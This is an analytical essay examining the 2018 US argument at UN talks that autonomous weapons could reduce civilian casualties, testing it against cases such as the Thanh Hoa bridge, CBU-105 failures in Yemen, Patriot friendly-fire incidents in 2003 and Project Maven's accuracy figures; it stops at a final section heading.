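# The US argument that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with humanitarian law

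## What the United States argued in 2018

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, and some want a treaty to ban them. The United States opposes such a treaty. It argues that existing law is sufficient, and that states should encourage autonomy in weapons because it could spare civilians. The main statement of the second argument is *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper of 40 short paragraphs that the United States submitted to an expert meeting that April.

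### The talks and the definition

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines and unexploded ordnance, among other things. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They decide by consensus, so a few states can hold up a new protocol.

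In 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which first met in November 2017. Any interested state may attend, along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered campaign groups (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2018). Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, so her tallies come from one side of the dispute. She counted 84 states at the meeting of 9–13 April 2018. By its end 26 states had called for a ban, including Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti, which did so that week. China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law. In November 2026 states agreed to continue the talks and left open whether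 any resulting measures would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US definition comes from a Pentagon policy of November 2012, Directive 3000.09. The full definition, which *Too Early for a Ban* (Evans, 2018) quotes, includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further human input. The Pentagon kept the definition when it revised the directive in January 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the Pentagon to extend the definition to software that picks targets for other weapons. The current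 definition depends on what the human does after activating the weapon, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, so quite old equipment can qualify.

### Three rules and a truck

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of this debate is about three of its rules. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy ammunition truck parked beside a village market.

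Distinction means the commander may direct the attack at the truck, which is a military objective, but not at the market or the shoppers. Proportionality means calling off the attack if it is likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the truck. Precautions are feasible steps to reduce the harm, such as checking that the truck carries ammunition, waiting until the market closes or choosing a smaller bomb.

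The United States restated the three rules in a later submission to the same group, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), and stressed that they impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, never on machines. It had taken the same position in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). On this view, people must be able to use a weapon lawfully, but the weapon itself need not be able to determine whether its target is lawful.

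### From driverless cars to paragraph 40

The 2018 paper opens with an analogy to civilian technology. Driverless cars may reduce road accidents and AI may improve diagnosis and surgery, so the potential of the same technologies to save lives in war "warrants close consideration". The only support is a footnote to three popular technology articles, which would not justify a stronger claim. War also differs from driving and medicine because weapons are used to harm people intentionally, and an enemy may try to fool the machine.

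The United States also argued that military efficiency and the protection of civilians converge. Apart from any legal requirement, it said, sound doctrine condemns indiscriminate and excessive force because it is costly and wastes scarce resources. In Iraq, US commanders had tried to limit damage to infrastructure under terrorist control so that reconstruction would be easier afterwards. The paper said that work on more precise weapons reflects "a convergence between military effectiveness and humanitarian protection". The 2017 paper contains an earlier version of the argument, that capabilities which reduce wasted fire and "friendly fire" also lower the risk to civilians. If armies want precision for their own reasons, they will pursue it without a treaty requiring them to. The Iraq example, though, concerns an attacker that expected to help with rebuilding, an incentive that a force trying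 to terrorize a city does not have.

The core of the 2018 paper is a list of five ways in which the technology could reduce risks to civilians, which the United States said it drew from existing state practice:

1. Weapons can destroy or disarm themselves when they miss or outlive their purpose. Anti-aircraft guns, for instance, often fire rounds that blow up in the air instead of falling on whoever is below.
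2. AI can make commanders more aware of civilians by searching more data than analysts could watch, as the Pentagon was then trying to do with surveillance video.
3. Better software can predict a weapon's effects, so that planners can pick a different weapon, aim point or angle of attack. US planners already had tools that estimated collateral damage in minutes where the work had once taken hours or days.
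4. Automating the identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets can make weapons more accurate, which allows fewer shots and smaller warheads. The AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, uses its own radar to steer itself to its target after launch.
5. Machines can reduce the need to shoot back at once in self-defense. The C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, gives commanders time to consider their response.

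In its conclusion, the United States wrote that technology is often put to uses wholly unlike earlier ones, and that emerging technology could create "entirely new capabilities" for reducing civilian casualties. In paragraph 40, it wrote that states should not stigmatize or ban the technology and should encourage "such innovation that furthers the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The United States therefore encouraged only innovation that serves the CCW's purposes, although its objection to a ban covered the technology as a whole.

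### The argument in numbered steps

The United States did not set its case out formally. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. Protecting civilians is a main purpose of IHL and of the CCW.
2. Autonomous functions in existing weapons and military software have reduced the risk to civilians.
3. Armies have their own reasons to want precise, economical force, so they will tend to develop and use these technologies in ways that also protect civilians.
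4. Emerging technologies in the area of LAWS could therefore reduce the risk further, partly through capabilities that nobody has built yet.
5. States should encourage technology that could reduce civilian harm, and should not stigmatize or ban it.
6. Conclusion: states should encourage innovation of this kind in the area of LAWS, and should not stigmatize or ban the technology.

The argument's step from existing weapons (premise 2) to future LAWS (premise 4) relies on the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of LAWS", which is broad enough to cover a self-destructing shell, a program that estimates blast damage and a future machine that searches for targets by itself. The C-RAM is the only system named in the 2018 paper that the United States calls an autonomous weapon, although in 2017 it had also described homing missiles as "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons". The record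 of a shell or a missile is evidence about a machine that searches for its own targets only to the extent that the two are alike. Much of the evidence concerns accuracy, meaning how close a weapon lands to the point someone aimed it at. A weapon that chooses its own targets also needs correct identification, meaning that the thing it aims at is what the attacker believes it to be.

The other is the step from "could reduce harm" (premise 4) to "should not be banned" (the conclusion). The step depends on premise 5, which the text never states. That premise is too strong, since a technology that could reduce harm could also cause it. Defending it would require showing that the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms, a comparison the 2018 paper does not make, and that a ban would deprive states of those benefits.

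In a later statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), delivered in September 2020, US delegates described how to obtain the technology's humanitarian benefits as one of the principal challenges it poses. This treats a missed benefit as something to be counted alongside the risks. The same month, the United States responded to eleven principles that the expert group had adopted. In that response, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it accepted that risk assessments should weigh benefits against potential risks.

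A weaker version of the conclusion is that a ban would be premature, which is how Evans, writing during the April meeting, summed up the US position. Evans also reported that in November 2017 US delegates had called even a non-binding code of conduct premature. This version is easier to defend than the one in paragraph 40. Uncertain benefits are a reason to wait before banning something, but they cannot show that a ban would be wrong once the uncertainty is resolved.

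### Fewer casualties, or better compliance?

The 2018 paper is mainly about the claim that autonomy will reduce civilian casualties. People often conflate this with the claim that autonomy will improve implementation of IHL, but the United States concedes in the paper's second paragraph that civilian casualties "do not necessarily reflect a violation" of the law.

The truck example shows that civilian casualties can occur without violations, and violations without casualties. If the commander had good reason to expect an empty street and five people walked into it, there are five casualties and perhaps no violation. A gunner who deliberately fires at the shoppers and misses commits a violation but causes no casualties. On the US view, mere accidents and equipment failures do not violate the law of war even when they kill civilians, so an unreliable weapon could increase casualties without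 increasing violations. A more accurate weapon could also save many lives without improving compliance, if the attacks were lawful anyway.

In places, the 2018 paper connects reducing civilian harm with implementing humanitarian law. The United States argued that better information about civilians would help commanders judge the expected harm, including harm they could not otherwise have foreseen, and find further precautions. Both tasks are part of applying the law, so doing them better improves its implementation.

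The papers of 2017 and 2019 develop this second claim. In 2017 the United States wrote that autonomy could in many cases "enhance the way law of war principles are implemented". Most of its examples reappear in 2018, but the 2017 paper also makes a specifically legal argument. If engineers can program how a weapon will behave in a given combat situation, they and the lawyers can consider the legal implications during development and build in measures that make civilian casualties less likely. With an ordinary weapon, most targeting questions can be answered only once the facts of a particular operation are known.

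The 2019 paper adds four mechanisms that, in the US account, could do more than reduce the risk of casualties. Weapons could keep system logs, which would help investigators establish how a weapon performed and how its operators used it. Weapons could also flag unusual uses for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments. Software updates could make a fielded weapon better at avoiding civilians. A weapon that tracked its own fire could record where its ordnance had failed to explode, which would help clearance teams and help states meet their duties under the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war. Logs and flags bear on compliance more directly than anything in the 2018 list because they would help establish whether someone broke the rules. All four mechanisms are proposals, and the United States named no weapon that already did any of these things.

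The United States also changed its view of what the law might require. In 2017 it cautioned that the existence of "smart" weapons did not necessarily oblige states to use them. In 2019 it suggested that using a reliable autonomous function could count as a feasible precaution. It gave the hypothetical example of a system that targets enemy forces entering an area and is more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. Using such a system, it wrote, might even be a precaution "that should be taken".

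These arguments differ from the claim that robots would behave better than soldiers, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a decade before the 2018 paper. *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), published by ASIS, an association of security professionals, relays his example of a robot pilot that spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, holds its fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from human failings, citing a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. He argued that robots need not protect themselves, feel no anger or fear, could combine more information faster, and might report abuses by the soldiers beside them. He wanted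 to build the laws of war into the machine but admitted that this left "daunting problems", including telling combatants from noncombatants.

The 2018 paper mentions neither Arkin nor robot ethics. It comes closest when it argues that robots keep soldiers out of the line of fire and so let them wait before shooting. This resembles Arkin's remark about self-protection, except that the soldiers are the ones who wait. Arkin's robot also applies the law itself, whereas the United States held that a weapon has no legal judgments to make.

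### Three uses of autonomy

The 2019 paper sets out a classification based on what the operator knows and intends, and the US commentaries of September 2020 repeat it. The last column below applies this classification to the 2018 examples, which the United States did not itself sort this way.

| Use of the autonomous function | US illustration (2019) | Examples from the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
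| To carry out an operator's intent to strike a specific target or group of targets | A missile that recognizes the emissions of the air-defense system at which the operator fired it | The AIM-120 and other guided weapons |
| To inform a decision about what to strike | A radar that locates the source of incoming shells | Video analysis; damage-estimation software |
| To select and engage specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon | A vehicle's protection system that shoots down incoming projectiles; anti-tank mines | The C-RAM |

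The legal analysis differs from row to row. The United States argued in 2019 that the analysis for the first row is almost exactly the same as for a "dumb" weapon, since the operator has already chosen the target. In the second, whether a commander may rely on the machine's assessment depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what the other evidence suggests and how urgent the decision is. The third places the greatest demands on the machine, which has to be reliable enough to carry out the commander's intention to hit whatever military objectives turn up.

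Self-destruct mechanisms fit none of the rows because they neither choose a target nor help anyone else choose one. The United States lists them among the precautions for the third use. Some weapons could fit more than one row. The CBU-105 is a bomb whose submunitions look for tanks and armored vehicles. If the crew uses it to attack a column they have seen, it carries out their intent, but each submunition determines which vehicle it hits. The clearest example of the third use in the 2018 paper is the C-RAM, which targets rockets and shells, not people.

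## Guided bombs, self-destructing munitions and defensive guns

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The United States cited the bombing of the Thanh Hoa bridge in the Vietnam War to show that guided weapons can spare civilians. By its account, hundreds of sorties (flights by single aircraft) failed to destroy the bridge over seven years, until "a handful of newly developed laser-guided bombs" succeeded.

The bridge carried a railway and two roads on a main supply route to the south. Lavalle (1976), in *The Tale of Two Bridges*, an official US Air Force history, describes the strikes that matter most for the comparison:

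| Date | Weapons | Damage | US aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1965 | 32 radio-guided missiles, 120 unguided 750-pound bombs | Charred; one road closed | 2 |
| 4 April 1965 | 48 aircraft loaded with eight unguided 750-pound bombs each | One span sagging, bridge still standing | 3 |
| 27 April 1972 | 5 TV-guided 2,000-pound bombs | Closed to vehicles | 0 |
| 13 May 1972 | 24 laser-guided bombs of 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, 48 unguided 500-pound bombs | Western span knocked off its support | 0 |

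The United States simplified the story. The "handful" was 24 laser-guided bombs, along with twice as many unguided ones, and North Vietnamese crews began repairs at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Breaking the Dragon's Jaw* (2011), which the 2018 paper cites in a footnote, the United States flew 871 sorties and lost 11 aircraft over the whole campaign. Four Navy aircraft broke the bridge in half on 6 October 1972, two carrying TV-guided bombs and two carrying unguided ones.

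The guided bombs of 1972 were also about three or four times as heavy as the bombs of 1965. Lavalle reports that over 300 bombs hit the bridge on 4 April 1965, and that it survived because 750-pound bombs were too small for it. That number of hits is hard to believe. Coonts and Tillman report in *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw* that pilots of the same type of aircraft averaged 5.5% direct hits, which would mean about 20 hits from the 384 bombs loaded that day. But size clearly mattered, because some of the guided missiles fired on 3 April hit the bridge and barely damaged it. The Thanh Hoa bridge was also unusually strong. By mid-May 1965, US aircraft had attacked 27 North Vietnamese bridges without laser guidance and destroyed all of them except Thanh Hoa.

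Other evidence supports the US point about efficiency better than this bridge does. On 11 May 1972, four aircraft carrying eight laser-guided bombs brought down three spans of the Paul Doumer bridge at Hanoi. Coonts and Tillman also cite a wartime survey that concluded jets with laser-guided bombs could destroy more than twenty times as many targets as the same number of jets with unguided bombs.

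### The arithmetic of accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the distance c from the aim point within which half the bombs land. Suppose that misses scatter equally in all directions around the aim point and follow a bell curve. One bomb then lands within a distance r of the aim point with probability

P = 1 − 2^(−(r/c)²)

When r equals c, this gives one half, as the definition requires. A single bomb misses with probability 2^(−(r/c)²), so n independent bombs all miss with probability 2^(−n(r/c)²). For a 90% chance of at least one hit, that figure must fall to 0.1, which requires

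n ≈ 3.32 × (c/r)²

since 3.32 is the power to which one must raise 2 to get 10. If a bomb has to land within 10 meters to count as a hit, an attacker needs 333 bombs when c is 100 meters and only 4 when c is 10 meters. Because the ratio is squared, making a bomb ten times as accurate cuts the number needed roughly a hundredfold.

The combat figures that Coonts and Tillman give are close to these round numbers. The circular error of unguided bombs in Vietnam was 450 feet at first and 365 feet later, compared with under 25 feet for laser-guided bombs. With the same 10-meter requirement, the formula gives about 410 bombs at 365 feet and 2 at 25 feet. The formula simplifies real attacks. Pilots dropped unguided bombs in strings, so the misses were not independent, and one hit may not destroy a bridge. About 15% of laser-guided bombs did not work properly.

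Guided bombs can greatly reduce the danger to people nearby. Of the 333 bombs in the example, about 167 land more than 100 meters from the aim point. With four guided bombs and a circular error of 10 meters, practically none do unless the guidance fails, as it could when cloud hid the target from the laser. This would have mattered a great deal at the Doumer bridge, which stood among compact villages.

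The 2018 paper gives no casualty figures for either bridge, so the lives saved are inferred from the number of bombs. That inference is reasonable for a single target but weaker for a whole war, because total harm depends on how many targets commanders choose as well as how many bombs go astray. Lavalle observed that the Air Force could attack more targets because each one needed fewer aircraft, and one fighter wing destroyed 106 bridges between 6 April and 30 June 1972.

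### Accuracy and identification

The Thanh Hoa bridge was fourteenth on a list of 94 targets that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in April 1964, before any laser-guided bomb existed. In a laser strike, a weapons officer in the back seat of an aircraft found the aim point through an optical sight and kept a laser on it until the bombs hit. A sensor in each bomb's nose detected the reflected light, and the bomb steered toward it. The TV-guided bomb could guide itself after release, but the officer first had to pick out the target on a screen.

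The formula above contains only distances from the aim point, so the result is the same whether a bridge, a barracks or a school stands there. If planners mistake a school for a barracks and drop four bombs with a circular error of 10 meters, the probability that at least one lands within 10 meters of the aim point is 94%. With a circular error of 100 meters, the probability is under 3%. Better accuracy protects people and buildings near a correctly identified target, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely to hit the wrongly chosen target.

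The United States placed the Thanh Hoa case under the heading of automating "target identification, tracking, selection, and engagement". The laser-guided bomb automated only the last part, the steering. The case is good evidence that a machine can deliver a weapon to a place that a person has picked, but it does not cover a LAWS's own choice of where to strike, which is the disputed part.

### Submunitions that look for tanks

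The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon automates part of the choice. Its maker, Textron, described the sequence in a data sheet quoted in Human Wrongs Watch's *Yemen* (2015):

1. An aircraft drops the bomb, which scatters ten canisters.
2. Each canister releases four submunitions, known as skeets, so one bomb carries forty.
3. Each skeet uses its sensors to look for a target such as an armored vehicle, and classifies what it finds.
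4. If it finds one, it explodes above the ground and drives a jet of metal downward.
5. If it finds none, it should destroy itself or, failing that, go dead.

Textron advertised two redundant self-destruct modes and a timer that disarms any unexploded skeet, "leaving a clean battlefield", in the words of an information sheet quoted by Truthout.

This search for vehicles is a real attempt at discrimination, whereas older cluster bombs scatter bomblets blindly. But the sensors detect a type of object, so they can't distinguish an enemy tank that is still fighting from an allied tank or one whose crew is trying to surrender. The weapon depends on the aircrew to send it somewhere with enemy vehicles and few others.

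The CBU-105 has a poor combat record in Yemen. A Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s there from 2015, and Saudi Arabia had ordered 1,300 of them. US export law allowed the transfer only of cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1%, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016), a campaign group. Eurasia Review's *Yemen* reports that in May 2011 a Pentagon agency had described the CBU-105 as the only cluster munition with a "compliant" submunition. But Human Rights Watch (2016) published photographs of canisters from separate attacks with skeets still attached. It later counted at least three attacks that left such canisters behind, in three governorates. Age does not explain the failures, at least in the latest of these attacks, because Human Rights Watch photographed a casing from February 2016 that was produced in July 2012.

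These photographs cannot establish a failure rate without the number of weapons dropped, but they do cast doubt on the 1% figure. Ten bombs carry 400 skeets, so a 1% failure rate allows only four failures, and a single canister that doesn't release its four skeets reaches that limit. Whatever the overall rate, the self-destruct features did not prevent unexploded munitions from being left on the battlefield in these cases.

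Residents and medical staff told Human Rights Watch (2015) that submunitions from a CBU-105 exploded on impact near the village of al-Amar on 27 April 2015 and wounded two or three people. One witness said one of them was a fighter, while others said at least two were civilians. Skeets should explode in the air over a vehicle, so the weapon seems to have malfunctioned there too. Common Dreams' *Coalition Dropping US-Made Cluster Bombs on Yemen* (2015) reports that Human Rights Watch used satellite images to place the weapons from one attack within 600 meters of several dozen buildings. Aircrews and their commanders chose that location, and the skeets' sensors could not correct the choice.

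Human Rights Watch campaigns against both cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, but the photographs it published are physical evidence that does not depend on its views. In 2018, two years after their publication, the United States presented the CBU-105 as an example of precise targeting without mentioning Yemen.

The United States also argued that the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty it has not joined, recognizes that submunitions designed to find a single target can avoid indiscriminate effects. That is correct, but the treaty exempts weapons that use them only if each weapon carries fewer than ten and meets other conditions. The CBU-105 carries forty, and Human Rights Watch notes that the treaty bans it.

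Self-destruction is a much older idea than AI. The United States traced it to a Hague convention of 1907, under which naval mines and torpedoes should become harmless once they have served their purpose, and also cited the CCW's protocol on land mines. Pentagon policy has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, which must finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A time limit would be useful in a LAWS because its surroundings can change after someone activates it, but it would not help the weapon tell a bus from an armored carrier.

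The examples also count against the US claim that armies have their own reasons to build safer weapons. States wrote the safeguards into treaties in 1907, and did so again for land mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties are a precedent for regulating autonomous weapons, but the United States opposed both regulation and a ban.

### Buying time with C-RAM

The humanitarian case for the C-RAM gun is indirect. When insurgents fire mortars at a base from a residential street and the shells keep landing, the commander has to silence the mortar quickly and may bombard the street without checking who lives there. If the gun destroys the shells in flight, the commander has time to look at the street through a drone's camera and perhaps send a patrol. A radar can also trace the shells back to the mortar, which reduces the chance of hitting the wrong house.

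This is plausible, and C-RAM's targets are also easier to identify than those of most weapons, since few civilian objects fly like a mortar shell. But the United States gave no figures for C-RAM and cited no source. It did not show that commanders protected by the gun shot back later or less often. A force can also use the extra time to prepare a heavier attack.

The public record is fuller for Patriot, a much larger US system that fires missiles at ballistic missiles and aircraft. In its August 2018 paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the United States described both Patriot and Phalanx, the gun system of which C-RAM is the land-based version, as defensive autonomous weapons that can strike projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each shot,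 and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the programmed criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably lost power. The Patriot crew lacked one set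 of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about one minute to decide and was trained to engage early and trust the system. It fired, but if it had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft.

Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes that commanders had put launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down, to allow a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false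 missile track, an officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so readying the launchers fired a missile, which searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The official summary reported by the Post says instead that the command center ordered the launch.

### What the investigators blamed

US Central Command found that the Tornado's attackers had followed their rules and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board, which examined the whole system, blamed poor identification equipment, poor communication between air-defense units, and an operating method that was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This method suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq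 there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. The panel recommended more human control, with new software, displays and training. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, replied that the report had confirmed the system performed as designed, according to SpaceNews. That may well be true, but the design may not have suited the war in Iraq.

The ratio of friends to enemies explains much of the danger. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count it made only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five hit a friend. When legitimate targets are rare, a low error rate for each harmless object can produce a high error rate for each shot. A LAWS searching for a few fighters in a city full of civilians would have the same problem. People on the ground also lack the transponders that were meant to identify the friendly aircraft.

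In its August 2018 paper, the United States wrote that failures like the Patriot cases "can often result from operator error" and that better training could prevent them. Training was part of the problem. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. But Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them, and that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then overruling it within seconds. He had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system, but similar errors were still occurring in tests when he wrote in 2017.

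Hawley would keep the automatic mode because, he argues, human operators could not keep up with a large salvo of missiles. His evidence supports automation against such salvos and caution where friends, enemies and bystanders share the same space. It also qualifies the US argument about time. C-RAM may give a commander more time to decide whether to bombard a street, but the machine, or a person inclined to trust it, still has to decide within seconds whether to fire at an incoming object.

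### Who knew the target

The 2018 paper also describes two weapons that fall between the laser-guided bomb and C-RAM. The US says the AIM-120 AMRAAM missile searches for the aircraft that the operator intends to hit. The Small Diameter Bomb II, still in development in 2018, weighs about 200 pounds and has a small warhead to limit damage around the target. Its radar and infrared sensors can also search for, classify and rank targets, so how much the crew knows about the target depends on how it uses the bomb.

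The table below sorts the weapons by one part of the threefold US classification, whether a person knew the specific target at launch.

| Weapon | Did a person know the specific target? | What the machine worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Yes | How to steer to the laser spot |
| AMRAAM | Yes, in the use the United States describes | Where the intended aircraft had gone |
| Small Diameter Bomb II | Yes if the crew assigned a target; no if the bomb searched for one | Which object to hit, when searching |
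| CBU-105 | Only the area or group of vehicles | Which vehicle each skeet should hit |
| C-RAM | Not when the crew switched it on | Which incoming object to shoot down |
| Patriot in 2003 | The crews thought so, but were wrong | That a friendly aircraft, or radar interference, was an enemy missile |

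## AI that looks for civilians and estimates harm

Many civilians die in war because commanders do not know they are present or planners underestimate how far a blast will reach. The United States argued in 2018 that AI could help with both problems by searching surveillance data for civilians and predicting a strike's effects.

Software that looks for civilians or estimates harm informs a person, who decides whether to attack. It would help as much with an ordinary bomb as with an autonomous weapon, and armies could still use it under a treaty that banned only autonomous weapons, so its benefits are not an argument against that treaty. Its record is still relevant to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that searched for its own targets would need similar software to identify them. How well the software works with human analysts gives some idea of how well it would work without them.

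### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to the Pentagon news article that the United States cited in 2018, developers were training the software to recognize 38 types of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) describes the early aim as finding possible militant hideouts to attack. The United States told the UN meeting only that greater awareness of civilians "could be" one result of better video analysis and gave no accuracy figures.

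The same software can search for targets or for civilians because it only detects what is in an image. A typical detector marks each object, labels it and gives the match a confidence score. People decide which labels matter, what score is high enough to report and what happens next. If the software marks a group of people beside a truck, an officer could put the truck on a target list or call off a strike because of the people. The score threshold should be high in a search for targets, where a false alarm may get someone killed, and low in a search for civilians, where the dangerous error is missing someone. Analysts then have to accept more false alarms in the search for civilians.

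By the 2026 war against Iran, the project had grown into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. At a Palantir conference that March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer picks a target on the screen, the system proposes a unit to strike it, a weapon and a direction of attack. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Anthropic's language model Claude, and officers can have the combined system list and rank targets. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Stanley's description, as Klare relays it, does not mention finding civilians.

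Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Defense One reported in December 2021 that an experimental Air Force program that had seemed about 90% accurate was only about 25% accurate once the task and camera angle changed. The technology has developed quickly since then, so these figures may understate what Maven could do in Iran. They also combine false alarms with misses, so they don't measure how often the software would overlook a civilian. They are still a warning for LAWS, because an analyst who doubts a label can rewatch the video or check another source, whereas an autonomous weapon would act on the label unless its engineers had built in a second check.

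### Estimating the damage before a strike

US planners were using software to estimate collateral damage before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 2012 Joint Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, sets out the method in five levels. Planners stop at the first level that shows a low risk.

1. They confirm that they have identified a valid target, and look for civilian or protected objects around it.
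2. They compare the distance to the nearest such object with the distance at which a general class of weapon could do harm.
3. They repeat the comparison for particular warheads, guidance systems and fuses.
4. They refine it by considering how the nearby buildings are constructed and how the weapon will arrive.
5. If the risk is still high, they estimate casualties from the area affected and the number of people likely to be there by day or by night.

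The output is a rating of low or high risk and, at the fifth level, an expected number of civilian casualties. This determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that during that year's invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. Whoever approves the strike must therefore still judge whether it is proportionate. The estimate protects civilians mainly at the earlier levels, where a planner may find that a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack would be enough.

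As the United States suggested, AI could give planners more recent information about who is nearby and let them rerun the calculation more often. But the calculation assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If planners have recorded a school as a barracks, they will not count the children inside as civilians, and even a fast, precise estimate will be too low. According to the instruction, the method also does not account for unknown passers-by or for secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off stored ammunition. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which examines errors in US counterterrorism strikes, has separate categories for both, as well as for misidentified targets and undetected civilians.

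### Why strikes kill civilians

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organization CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses), has studied such errors since the Iraq war. His work is the best independent support for the US argument, although he did much of it under government contract. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) drew on several thousand incidents and distinguished harm to bystanders from attacks on civilians mistaken for fighters. It noted that precision-guided weapons do not protect civilians in the second case.

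They proposed four uses of AI as promising places to start. The table sets these beside the errors that a damage estimate can miss.

| What goes wrong | Why the estimate can miss it | AI aid that Lewis and Ilachinski propose |
|---|---|---|
| People walk into the area | Planners made the estimate earlier | An alert when more people appear near the target |
| Something at the site has changed | Planners worked from old images | A comparison of older and newer images |
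| A crew loses the target's vehicle and follows a civilian one | The estimate takes the target's identity as given | An alert that the vehicle is no longer the same one |
| The target is a marked hospital or ambulance | The same | Recognition of the red cross and similar symbols |
| Ammunition or fuel at the target explodes | The method leaves it out | None of the four |

None of these needs a weapon that selects its own targets. In 2022 they were mostly proposals, though Australian forces had tested the recognition of protected symbols in the field. A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 illustrates what they might achieve. It killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and failed to see children outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). An alert might have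 saved the children if another camera had covered the area around the car. It would not have shown that the driver was an aid worker, because software that recognizes a man and a car cannot tell whether the man is a fighter.

The strongest results that Lewis and Ilachinski report came from work done without AI. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan kept a thorough record of civilian harm in a spreadsheet, and analysts looked for patterns in it. They found, for example, that some air strikes called in to rescue troops under fire continued after the danger had passed. Commanders changed their rules, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. AI could speed up this kind of learning, but forces would still have to keep records and commanders would still have to act on them.

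Lewis and Ilachinski doubted that militaries would build the protective tools. They knew of none that was choosing capabilities for their value in protecting civilians, and noted that militaries had bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively. They called what remained "a matter of will". This weakens the US claim that military self-interest and civilian protection converge. Both may favor better guidance systems, but there may still be no one willing to fund an alert that warns a pilot not to fire.

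### Safer strikes, and more of them

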